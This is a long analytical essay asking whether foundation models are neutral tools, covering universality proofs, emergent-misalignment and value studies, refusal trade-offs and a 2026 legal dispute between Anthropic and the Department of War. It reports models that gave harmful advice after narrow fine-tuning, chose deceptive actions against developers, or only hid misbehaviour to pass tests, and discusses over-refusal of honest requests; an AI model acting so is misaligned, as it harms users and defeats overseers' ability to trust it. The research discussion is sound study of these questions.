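Each comparison covers a different aspect of the business. The comparison with utilities resembles Altman's, and Catalaize's *Andrej Karpathy* adds that the cost of training corresponds to the cost of building power stations. In the comparison with chip plants, the plants correspond to the laboratories that produce the models. An operating system is the software on which other programs run, and Karpathy placed models at the stage computing had reached in the 1960s. According to Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?*,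 this means the machines are so expensive that people share central ones over a network.

None of this concerns blame. But if a prompt is a program, whoever writes the prompt looks like a programmer, and we don't usually hold a computer manufacturer responsible for what programmers do. A defender of neutrality could build on that. (The operating system is the least helpful of the three comparisons for this purpose, because it decides which programs may open which files.)

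Moor's distinction between a computer and its programs complicates the comparison, because a model is physically part of a program, a file of numbers that software uses on an ordinary computer. But a program can itself be a universal machine. Spreadsheets, for example, can be made to do very general computation, and there are now mathematical proofs that a language model can be a universal machine.

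### What the universality theorems prove

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved computational universality for a commercial model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They used a Lag system, an older formal system that works somewhat like a language model generating text. A typical rule is "if the string begins with *ab*, add *c* to the end". The system applies the matching rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats the process with the new string.

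"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates Neary and Woods's machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and puts them all into one system prompt. It then tests a language model on each pair of symbols that a rule covers. The model answered correctly in all 2,027 cases. Every computation in the Lag system is a sequence of these steps, so the model can carry out any computation the Lag system can.

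The proof assumes the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which the researchers ensured by turning off random sampling. It also needs a string that can grow without limit, a procedure that feeds the string to the model two symbols at a time, and a way for the model to add two symbols at once when the string must grow. The further conclusion that the model can compute anything computable relies on the Church–Turing thesis.

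This method of computing is too slow to be practical. Moving the simulated tape head one square to the right within a string of *n* symbols takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps, each of which is a call to the model. With 100 symbols, one move takes 980,400 calls.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a different theorem, about prompting in general. It concerns the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models:

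There is a Transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, and the same prompt works for every input to that function.

The same network works for every function, and each function needs only one prompt for all its inputs. The prompt is a program in a tiny language with seven kinds of instruction, such as moving left or writing a 1. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens) and a network that always picks its top-scoring token. It also lets the network write out as many intermediate steps as the computation requires. Qiu and colleagues designed the network themselves, so their theorem shows that a universal network exists but doesn't cover any model a company has trained.

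*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) concludes that training on human text doesn't make a model universal. Training instead improves what the researchers call programmability, the ease of finding a prompt that gets the desired behaviour. They used networks with fixed random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates each symbol of a Lag system into an input for the network and translates the network's output back. Above a certain size, the networks carried out all 1,857 rules of a universal system.

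### What universality leaves open

The theorems show that some prompt exists for every computation, but they don't establish how the model behaves by default. A network with random weights answers an English question with gibberish, and a commercial assistant answers it politely, but both can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues show that, under their decoding procedure, even a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three can imitate any Turing machine. A model trained to talk pensioners out of their savings could also be universal, so universality can't be what makes a model neutral.

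In these proofs the user does determine everything, because the system prompt lists every rule. Someone who used Gemini this way would be a programmer and would deserve a programmer's credit or blame. But almost nobody uses a model like this, and an ordinary computer would do the same job much faster.

Even if universality means that a suitable prompt always exists, users aren't necessarily at fault for a bad answer, because they may have had little chance of finding that prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues come close to saying that a model's failure at a reasoning task is in principle a failure to find the right prompt. They also describe further training as "shifting the responsibility of prompt engineering away from the user". They are explaining why models became easier to use, but the phrase also fairly describes the developer taking over part of the programmer's job.

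### Anna's reference

If a user gives the numbers 7, 3 and 5 to a program that sorts them in ascending order, the result is 3, 5, 7. Programmers have invented dozens of sorting methods, some much faster than others, but every correct one returns this list. The user can work out the correct answer without knowing who wrote the program.

Suppose a manager types: "Write a reference for Anna. She kept our books for three years, made few mistakes and was often late. She wants a job running a shop's accounts." Thousands of quite different letters would satisfy this request.

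| | What the manager supplied | What the training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | three years of bookkeeping | how much of the letter it takes up |
| Accuracy | few mistakes | whether Anna is "careful" or "outstanding" |
| Lateness | she was often late | whether the letter mentions it, and how gently |
| New job | running a shop's accounts | whether the letter vouches for skills nobody described |
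| Form | a reference | length, tone and the strength of the recommendation |

Let A(*q*) be the set of outputs that would satisfy a request *q*. For the sorting request, A(*q*) has one member, so the request alone determines the output. If the request for a reference left only ten yes-or-no questions open, such as whether to mention the lateness, A(*q*) would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members, and the real number is far larger. The manager's wording determines this set, and the model's default, P(*y* | *q*, M), determines which letter she is likely to get.

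This difference would remain if random sampling were turned off. The model would write the same letter every time, but the manager still wouldn't have chosen whether it was candid. She could choose by adding instructions on length, warmth and lateness, each of which would rule out some possible letters. If she went on until only one letter was left, she would have written it herself. People use the model because it makes these choices for them, so they can't claim that they alone determined the result.

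The manager can read the draft before she signs it, and she is responsible for what she signs. The model can still have shaped the letter, just as a secretary can shape a letter that her manager signs. The draft also affects other people. If the model usually leaves out lateness, employers who receive letters from a thousand managers will find it harder to tell punctual applicants from late ones, even though no manager meant to mislead anyone.

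### Compilers, operating systems and default settings

Ordinary software also fills gaps in what it is told to do. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, chooses where to keep each number and in what order to do independent steps. An operating system decides which program runs next. A request to sort customers by surname leaves open which of two Smiths comes first, so the sorting program has to settle the order. A defender of the view that models are neutral may ask why filling gaps should make a model less neutral if it doesn't make a computer less neutral.

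Most of a compiler's choices affect a program's speed but not its output, because the definition of the programming language fixes what the program must compute. However, the C language leaves some cases undefined, and compilers have caused security holes by handling them in ways that programmers didn't expect. If a compiler filled gaps the way a foundation model does, it would accept the instruction "pay the staff fairly" and decide the wages itself.

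Default settings are a better example for the defender because they change results that people care about, but we don't treat them as neutral. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, although users could switch in a few seconds. Moor compared writing a program to building a house, where the builder must decide many things that even detailed specifications leave out. He called the resulting values "invisible programming values". His example was SABRE, an American Airlines reservation system with a built-in bias toward the company's own flights. SABRE sometimes suggested those flights when better ones were available. Braniff, a rival airline, sued, claiming the bias had contributed to its financial troubles.

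Moor added that an honest reservation system would also require choices, such as whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many flights to show at once. Ordinary software is therefore open to the same kind of assessment as models, so comparing models to it doesn't exempt them.

People still make and correct choices differently in a conventional program than in a foundation model. A programmer can list the rules that order the flights, and if one of them favours American Airlines, she can delete it. Programmers can also correct choices that nobody noticed at first. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never produced two independent faults at once, which is what happened in the accident of 1979. Programmers soon changed the simulator to include such cases. Nobody wrote a rule about Anna's lateness, so a developer who disliked the model's habit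 would have no line to delete. She would have to change the system prompt or train the model further, then test many letters to see whether the habit had gone and whether other habits had changed too.

### Doctorow's missing computer

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued against restricting computers because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the one we dislike. He compared computers to wheels and said that lawmakers treat them like cars. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to bank robbers. A legislator can, however, ban hands-free phones from cars, because a car without one is still a car.

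The closest thing to a computer that can't run certain programs, Doctorow argued, is a complete computer with spyware on it, "a computer on which remote parties set policies without the computer user's knowledge". Sony, for example, put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop people from copying them. Doctorow admitted that some programs would alarm him too, but he thought banning them wouldn't work and the attempt would lead to surveillance.

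Mathematics supports part of his claim. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A perfect filter for unwanted programs is therefore impossible, but imperfect filters exist, such as phones that run only approved apps.

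Doctorow said nobody could build a general-purpose computer that refuses only unwanted programs, and the universality proofs suggest that foundation models, as computers, are no exception. They can write contracts, code and limericks, and developers train them to decline certain requests. But Gemini and the Llama model that Lewandowski and colleagues tested could both imitate a universal machine even after post-training. Either could in principle run an unwanted program coded as pairs of symbols, and no single step would reveal the program's purpose. This would hardly help the user, who would need to have the program already.

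A processor receives instructions such as "add these two numbers", which occur in both hospital records systems and viruses. A model that answers requests in English receives a description of what the user wants, often including the purpose, and its response can depend on that description. As with Grok, the developer can therefore treat requests differently, however unreliably, while a chip maker can't. Doctorow's argument is a reason not to blame the chip maker for a virus, but it doesn't extend to a developer whose model writes one for someone who asked for it in plain words.

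Doctorow's locked computer also has two parts, the general machine and the software that restricts it, and an owner who removes the software gets the general machine back. Some hosted services add separate filters like this, but post-training leaves no separate part to remove. If someone retrained a downloaded model to stop declining requests, the model would still write Anna's reference in one way rather than another.

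## Learned dispositions and the user's control of the result

If the user's input fixed the content of the result, different models would give the same result for the same input, as correct sorting programs do. Anna's reference suggests that foundation models don't work this way, but that example is invented. Researchers can test this by training two copies of one model on different material and asking both the same questions. Apart from chance variation, any difference in the answers must come from the training.

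### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with code that contained a security hole, without any warning about it. They then asked the retrained model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

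*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the model's answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against the wishes or interests of the people a model is supposed to serve. The journal version of their paper appeared in Nature in January 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, says that the retrained model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and that the original model never did. Nature Asia's English summary adds that the effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba, and that it remains unclear how the effect spreads from one task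 to another.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it, for a class on computer security. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore came from examples of an assistant giving people insecure code they hadn't asked for, not from the code alone.

The model in this experiment advised the user to electrocute themselves, although the user had asked an innocent question and the training examples were only about programming. But the researchers chose the training material because it was bad, so the result, like those with slanted writing assistants, shows what training can do, not what commercial models are like.

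The size of the effect also depends on how researchers score the answers. In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers repeatedly and found misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judging model and how they treated scores exactly on the cut-off. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological answers. Perhaps any unusual training weakens the effects of some of a model's earlier training, without giving it anything like a villainous character.

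This is a good objection to dramatic descriptions of emergent misalignment, but it doesn't show that users control the result. Someone who trains a model to like unfashionable paintings hasn't asked it to give harmful advice, and neither has the person who later receives the advice.

Comparison groups help when judges are unreliable, because a judge that is too strict will mark down both groups. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with downloadable weights on 5,400 answers about medicine, law or security. For each subject, they trained one version on subtly harmful answers and one on sound answers. Every version then answered each of eight open questions 30 times. The versions trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies between 16.7 and 35 per cent of the time. None of the others exceeded 0.42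 per cent, or one reply in 240.

One explanation is that models already contain internal patterns corresponding to different characters, and that narrow training strengthens a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified such a pattern and called it a "toxic persona". Vetter and colleagues tested the idea by strengthening patterns directly in models they had trained only on sound answers. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a pattern that is normally active when somebody urges a model to be "evil" or "uncensored" produced misaligned replies 62 per cent of the time. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns almost never produced any.

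Domingues and colleagues tested the newest models. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the subject of the training, so that a model trained on bad medical advice, for instance, got no marks for giving more of it. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

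Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. A rate that goes from 20 to 60 per cent gives a Δ of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306. For 12 of the datasets the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly shifted.

The two most recent models shifted least, with Gemma-4-31B scoring 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scoring 0.001. Developers may be solving the problem, but the researchers suspect that their method partly explains the Qwen result, because it adjusts only some of a model's weights and leaves much of Qwen's unusual design untouched. Gemma 4 still scored 0.425 on deception. However, all the models already had high rates of deception on these items before fine-tuning, which leaves less room for a rise and makes any given rise look larger.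 The researchers trained each model on each dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

Even if newer models resist bad training, that wouldn't make them neutral. A model that stays honest after someone trains it on lies has a good and very stable disposition.

### Questionnaires and real conversations

Researchers have mostly tested whether ordinary commercial models have tendencies of their own by giving them questionnaires written for people. An early result favoured the view that the models are neutral. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) asked the model then behind ChatGPT to elaborate on statements such as "It is important to him/her to form his/her views independently." They counted words associated with ten basic human values in the replies and found "little evidence of explicit value bias".

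But each of these prompts told the model which value to write about. The experiment therefore showed that the model could write about many different values on request. It didn't test which values the model would favour if the user hadn't mentioned any.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing defaults. He gave 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour to 21 models from six companies, which rated how wrong each was from 0 to 4. The examples included a student copying a classmate's answers and an employee joking with competitors about his firm's poor year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study. On average, the models were harsher than the Americans about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience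 to authority and acts that people find degrading.

There is no particular reason why a model should share the views of average Americans in 2015, so distance from that average isn't a fault in itself. The important finding for user determination is that the models responded differently to the same question. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, with OpenAI's forming an especially clear group, and at nearly every company the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis says he can't tell which stage of training caused these differences. The sample of questions was also small, and he had only one human sample to compare the models with.

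In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. They asked each question in 625 contexts that varied factors such as the economic situation and the pressure to conform, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition, power and benevolence.

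The average distance between humans on these ten scales was 0.527. Measured from the human average, Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608, GPT-5 at 0.974 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. All three companies have since released newer models. Every model received the same questions in the same contexts, so the users' wording can't explain why their results differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values, which they define as stable preferences across a range of contexts.

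The researchers' evidence that these preferences are "rigid" is weaker. Some of it comes from a task in which models guess which emoji goes with a tweet. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o often repeated the same wrong guess, but that is hardly evidence of a moral value. The researchers also predicted how much intervention it would take to change a model's answers for 20 combinations of model and value. They predicted that only fine-tuning would work for five of these, but on a second dataset a prompt was enough for four of the five. A user who knows what to ask for can evidently change many of these scores.

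Another weakness of questionnaires is that few users ask a chatbot to rate disloyalty from 0 to 4. Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied real conversations in *Values in the Wild* (2025). From 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude in one week of February 2025, they selected about 308,000 that called for subjective judgment and used Claude to label the values in its own replies. They found more than 3,000 values, most commonly practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3 per cent.

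Claude's resistance to users is hard to explain if users determine the result, because people seldom ask an assistant to oppose them. Much of Claude's other behavior could reflect the requests, since someone who wants help with a business letter is likely to get a professional tone from any assistant. To separate Claude's contribution from the user's, the researchers would have had to test other models on the same conversations. They were also studying their employer's product and used that product to do the labelling.

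Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that models have goals of their own. He argues that evolution gave living things drives that help keep them alive. A model has no need to keep itself alive, so its goals come from users' prompts. This may be right about drives, but Heylighen defines values more broadly, as systematic preferences, and accepts that models implicitly absorb human values from their training text. His argument is therefore about whether a model wants anything, and a model that wants nothing could still tend to advise people who are unsure about their jobs to resign.

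### Stable tendencies and artifacts of the test

A more serious objection is that the tests may not measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the results of surveys of models' cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions. How close a model was to a culture on some issues did not reliably predict how close it was on others, and prompts telling a model to adopt a cultural perspective had erratic effects. Small choices by researchers could therefore produce quite different accounts of the same model's values.

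If a model gives one answer when "agree" comes first and the opposite answer when it comes second, its reported opinion mostly reflects the order of the options. Kirgis used a single format, so some of the differences he found between models may come from that format. Zhang and colleagues varied the situations in their prompts much more thoroughly, but they still had models choose answers from a scale.

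Sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out a stable difference between models, however. Suppose researchers ask about leaving a job in three wordings, 100 times each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answers urging the user to leave | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 55 | 80 |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Model C | 60 | 75 | 65 |

Changing the wording shifts both A and B by 25 answers, but A recommends leaving to more people than B does under each wording, so it is reasonable to say that A is more inclined to recommend it. Whether A or C recommends leaving more often depends on the wording, so a researcher who tried only the first wording would report a difference that the second reverses.

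A tendency should also show up in tasks that people give a model. Emergent misalignment is better evidence of this than the questionnaires, because the models gave harmful advice in their own words. Kirgis found some agreement between his models' ratings and the language of their explanations, but the explanations came from the same survey. For example, xAI's models used words connected with care and fairness less often than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A stronger test would have several models write a thousand references each and count how often each one mentions lateness.

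Finally, a disposition should last until somebody changes it, though it need not be permanent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse emergent misalignment, but the user of a hosted model usually can't retrain it. Domingues and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which some fixes only hid the problem, so that models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

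By these standards, emergent misalignment is a well-established effect of training, though its exact size is uncertain. There is fairly good evidence that commercial models differ in their moral defaults. Measurements of a particular model's values to two decimal places deserve much less confidence.

The unreliability of the tests helps the defender less than it may seem. If models' answers were pure noise, they wouldn't favour one set of values, but the user wouldn't have determined them either. Someone who gets the opposite advice because she ended her question with a full stop didn't choose that advice. And if a model responds erratically when a user explicitly tells it which perspective to take, as Khan and colleagues found, the user has less control than the defence requires.

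### The base model as a neutral core

A defender of the neutrality claim could accept all this and attribute it to post-training. On this view, the base model, a record of what people have written, is neutral, and the assistant is a product a company builds on it. A base model has defaults too, but perhaps they come from humanity at large and not from the developer.

Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that base models' answers were more widely scattered than those of the assistants made from them. Post-training concentrated the answers and moved them in a direction that differed between model families. But widely scattered answers can still lean one way on average. It matters more whether the developer's choice of text affects what the base model tends to do.

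Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The first learned from unfiltered web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the unfiltered web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

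They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own aims. The researchers used eight formats for each question and reversed the order of the options in half of them to guard against the problem with questionnaires. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles and similar material, but not those in questions drawn from textbooks.

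| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary web text scored 45 per cent on the article questions, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two options. It would be odd to call a tendency to deceive one's developers 45 per cent of the time neutral, though a defender might do so because the score is near chance. Other models with the same design scored as low as 9 per cent because the researchers had trained them on different text.

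The fourth model chose the misaligned action only 6 per cent of the time on the textbook questions, even though it had seen no documents written for them. This suggests that it had not merely memorised the right answers to the article questions. The documents about bad behaviour, by contrast, made no difference to the textbook results.

Post-training did not remove the difference. The researchers gave all four models the same post-training, then tested them on the article questions with a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training data included added documents about well-behaved AI. A company that builds on a base model therefore inherits some of its tendencies, at least when post-training is this light.

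These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and they couldn't yet carry out the long tasks in which deception would matter most. The researchers trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Commercial developers also do much more post-training, which might override more of what a model learned earlier. But even if pretraining doesn't decide everything, a difference of 36 percentage points between two base models is enough to show that a base model isn't a neutral record that would be the same whoever compiled it.

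Research on emergent misalignment also traces some tendencies back to pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant internal patterns exist before the model is fine-tuned on bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained model's internal response to a question could help predict how misaligned its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns they had identified, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Fine-tuning models on those human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The stories may be a source of the patterns,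 but they don't seem to be enough to make an assistant misaligned.

A defender of neutrality could still point to the training program or to an untrained network. Both are arguably neutral, but neither is what people would call a foundation model. The training program raises the probability of whatever token comes next, whether the text is a sermon or a ransom note. An untrained network has no tendencies concerning jobs or loyalty, because its weights are random. But neither can produce a reference for Anna. A model becomes useful by learning from a particular body of text, and it acquires tendencies from the same text.

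Developers who try to leave the web as it is still have to decide which pages to collect, which duplicates and spam to remove, and how much weight to give each kind of writing. Tice and colleagues started from a collection that its makers had already tuned to improve scores on standard tests. They found that adding documents about well-behaved AI during only the last 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well, when measured after post-training, as adding them throughout. So a developer can change some of these tendencies by altering a small part of base training.

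### Tendencies that nobody intended

A model can be value-laden even if nobody intended to give it values. Tice and colleagues meant their fourth model to behave well, so on Kroes and van de Poel's account it may embody that aim. Nobody meant the model trained on web text to choose deception nearly half the time, so on the same account this tendency isn't an embodied value. On Klenk's account, which is based on the actions an artifact makes more likely, both models' tendencies could count as embodied values. User determination fails in both cases because the tendencies come from training rather than from the user, whether or not anyone intended them.

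The developer's intentions matter more for blame. Suppose a company buys 5,000 medical answers to train a model for a clinic and doesn't notice that many of them are subtly wrong. A patient then asks the model an ordinary question, and it gives him cruel advice about his marriage. The company never wanted the model to discuss marriage. It should have checked the medical answers, but it is surely less to blame than a company that set out to build a cruel model.

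A company's responsibility for the unexpected effects of fine-tuning a model depends partly on what it could have known. In 2024 hardly anyone would have expected that training a model on bad medical answers would affect its advice about marriage. Since then Betley and colleagues have reported the effect in Nature, and other researchers have released tests for it, so a company that fine-tunes a model without testing it on unrelated questions has a weaker excuse.

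Even careful developers can't always predict what a change will do, though. Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI to one model's training data. After post-training, that model made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to remove in later training, but they don't have a firm explanation. A developer could reasonably have expected the opposite. It could defend itself by saying that it had tested the model and been surprised, which is a different defence from saying that the user decided what the model would do.

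## Refusals and service that depends on the request

Refusals are the trained disposition users are most likely to notice, because a refusal stops them getting what they asked for. A refusal also looks like a clear failure of content-blindness, since a neutral instrument ought to work the same way whatever the purpose, but ordinary devices also restrict what users can do. A circuit breaker cuts the power when too many appliances are running, a lorry's speed limiter holds it to 90 kilometres an hour even on an empty motorway, and many colour copiers won't copy a banknote. People don't generally think a circuit breaker has opinions, so a defender of neutrality can fairly ask why a model's refusals should count against its neutrality.

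### Breakers, speed limiters and banknotes

A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whether the appliances are drying clothes or forging number plates. A 16-amp breaker on a 230-volt supply, for example, can carry about 3.7 kilowatts and will trip if the appliances draw much more. Similarly, a speed limiter responds to speed, so a lorry carrying vaccines has the same top speed as one carrying stolen televisions.

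The copier is more like a model because it responds to what is on the page. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified in 2002, and some copiers will not copy any page on which they detect it. The restriction applies equally to a forger and to a teacher making a worksheet about money.

On Kroes and van de Poel's account, all these devices embody values, because somebody designed them to prevent fires, crashes or forgery. Tools that refuse are therefore not perfectly neutral, and refusing isn't enough to distinguish a model from a tool. The important difference is that a breaker's refusal depends only on a measured quantity, regardless of the user's purpose, while a model's refusal can depend on anything the words of a request convey. A model refuses a request *x* with probability P(refuse | *x*, M).

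Suppose two men ask which common medicines are dangerous with alcohol. One mentions that he is looking after his mother (request *x*₁), and the other that his wife has just taken out life insurance in his favour (request *x*₂). The same list would answer both, but a model might well give it only to the first man. The difference

D = P(refuse | *x*₂, M) − P(refuse | *x*₁, M)

measures how much the apparent purpose matters. For a breaker, the corresponding difference is zero.

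A good pharmacist would also treat the two men differently, so a large D isn't a defect in itself. But the model usually can't check what people tell it, and the second man can ask again without mentioning the insurance. Its developer therefore has to decide which mistakes to risk. If *p* is the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm of answering a malicious request and *B* the benefit of answering an honest one, refusing does better on average when

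*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

As an invented example, suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a model refuses 90 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 90 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones, so over 99 per cent of the requests it refuses are honest. That trade-off might be reasonable for questions about pathogens but absurd for questions about paracetamol. An engineer can set a circuit breaker's limit largely from the temperature at which cable insulation fails, but a model's developer has to make a moral judgment about how bad it is to answer a malicious request compared with refusing an honest one.

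Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to make judgments of this kind. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that the company announced in January 2026 that it would train the model on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil "good judgment", instead of a hard-coded list of rules. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that people are used to dealing with only two kinds of entity, "people and tools", and that a hammer doesn't talk to its owner. The drawback is that, unlike a circuit breaker, whose limit can be printed on its casing, a model that relies on good judgment can't come with a complete list of what it will refuse.

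### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

An unpredictable refusal could be dangerous for a military customer. In 2026 this concern became part of a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work.

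Judge Rita Lin distinguished the different kinds of limit involved in the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, which can lead them to refuse requests. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards outside the model that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, which is a contract.

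| | Usage policy | Trained refusal | Outside safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | what the customer may do | what the model will do | which activity can continue |
| If the customer ignores the limit | the model may still comply | the model declines | the safeguard may intervene |
| On Claude Gov | barred two military uses | some safety training remained | recorded risk scores but couldn't intervene |

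In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company did allow the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

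On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By the company's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

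On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal designations under two statutes.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum of 2 March, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said publicly that month that policy preferences "baked into the model" would "pollute the supply chain". The complaint in the memorandum is about separation from the maker, since the fear was that Anthropic would interfere after delivery. The public complaint is about content-blindness, and would apply even if Anthropic had gone out of business the day after it delivered the model.

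### Two rulings on the same model

In a ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no explanation in the government's record of how Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that, once a model was running on the department's systems, the company couldn't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before anyone used it. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

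Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The statute in her case, Section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with its stated fears. On 4 March, for example, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

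Anthropic lost its other case. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's designation under Section 4713, a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (A Bloomberg Law report quoted in PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) wrongly credits the majority opinion to Henderson.)

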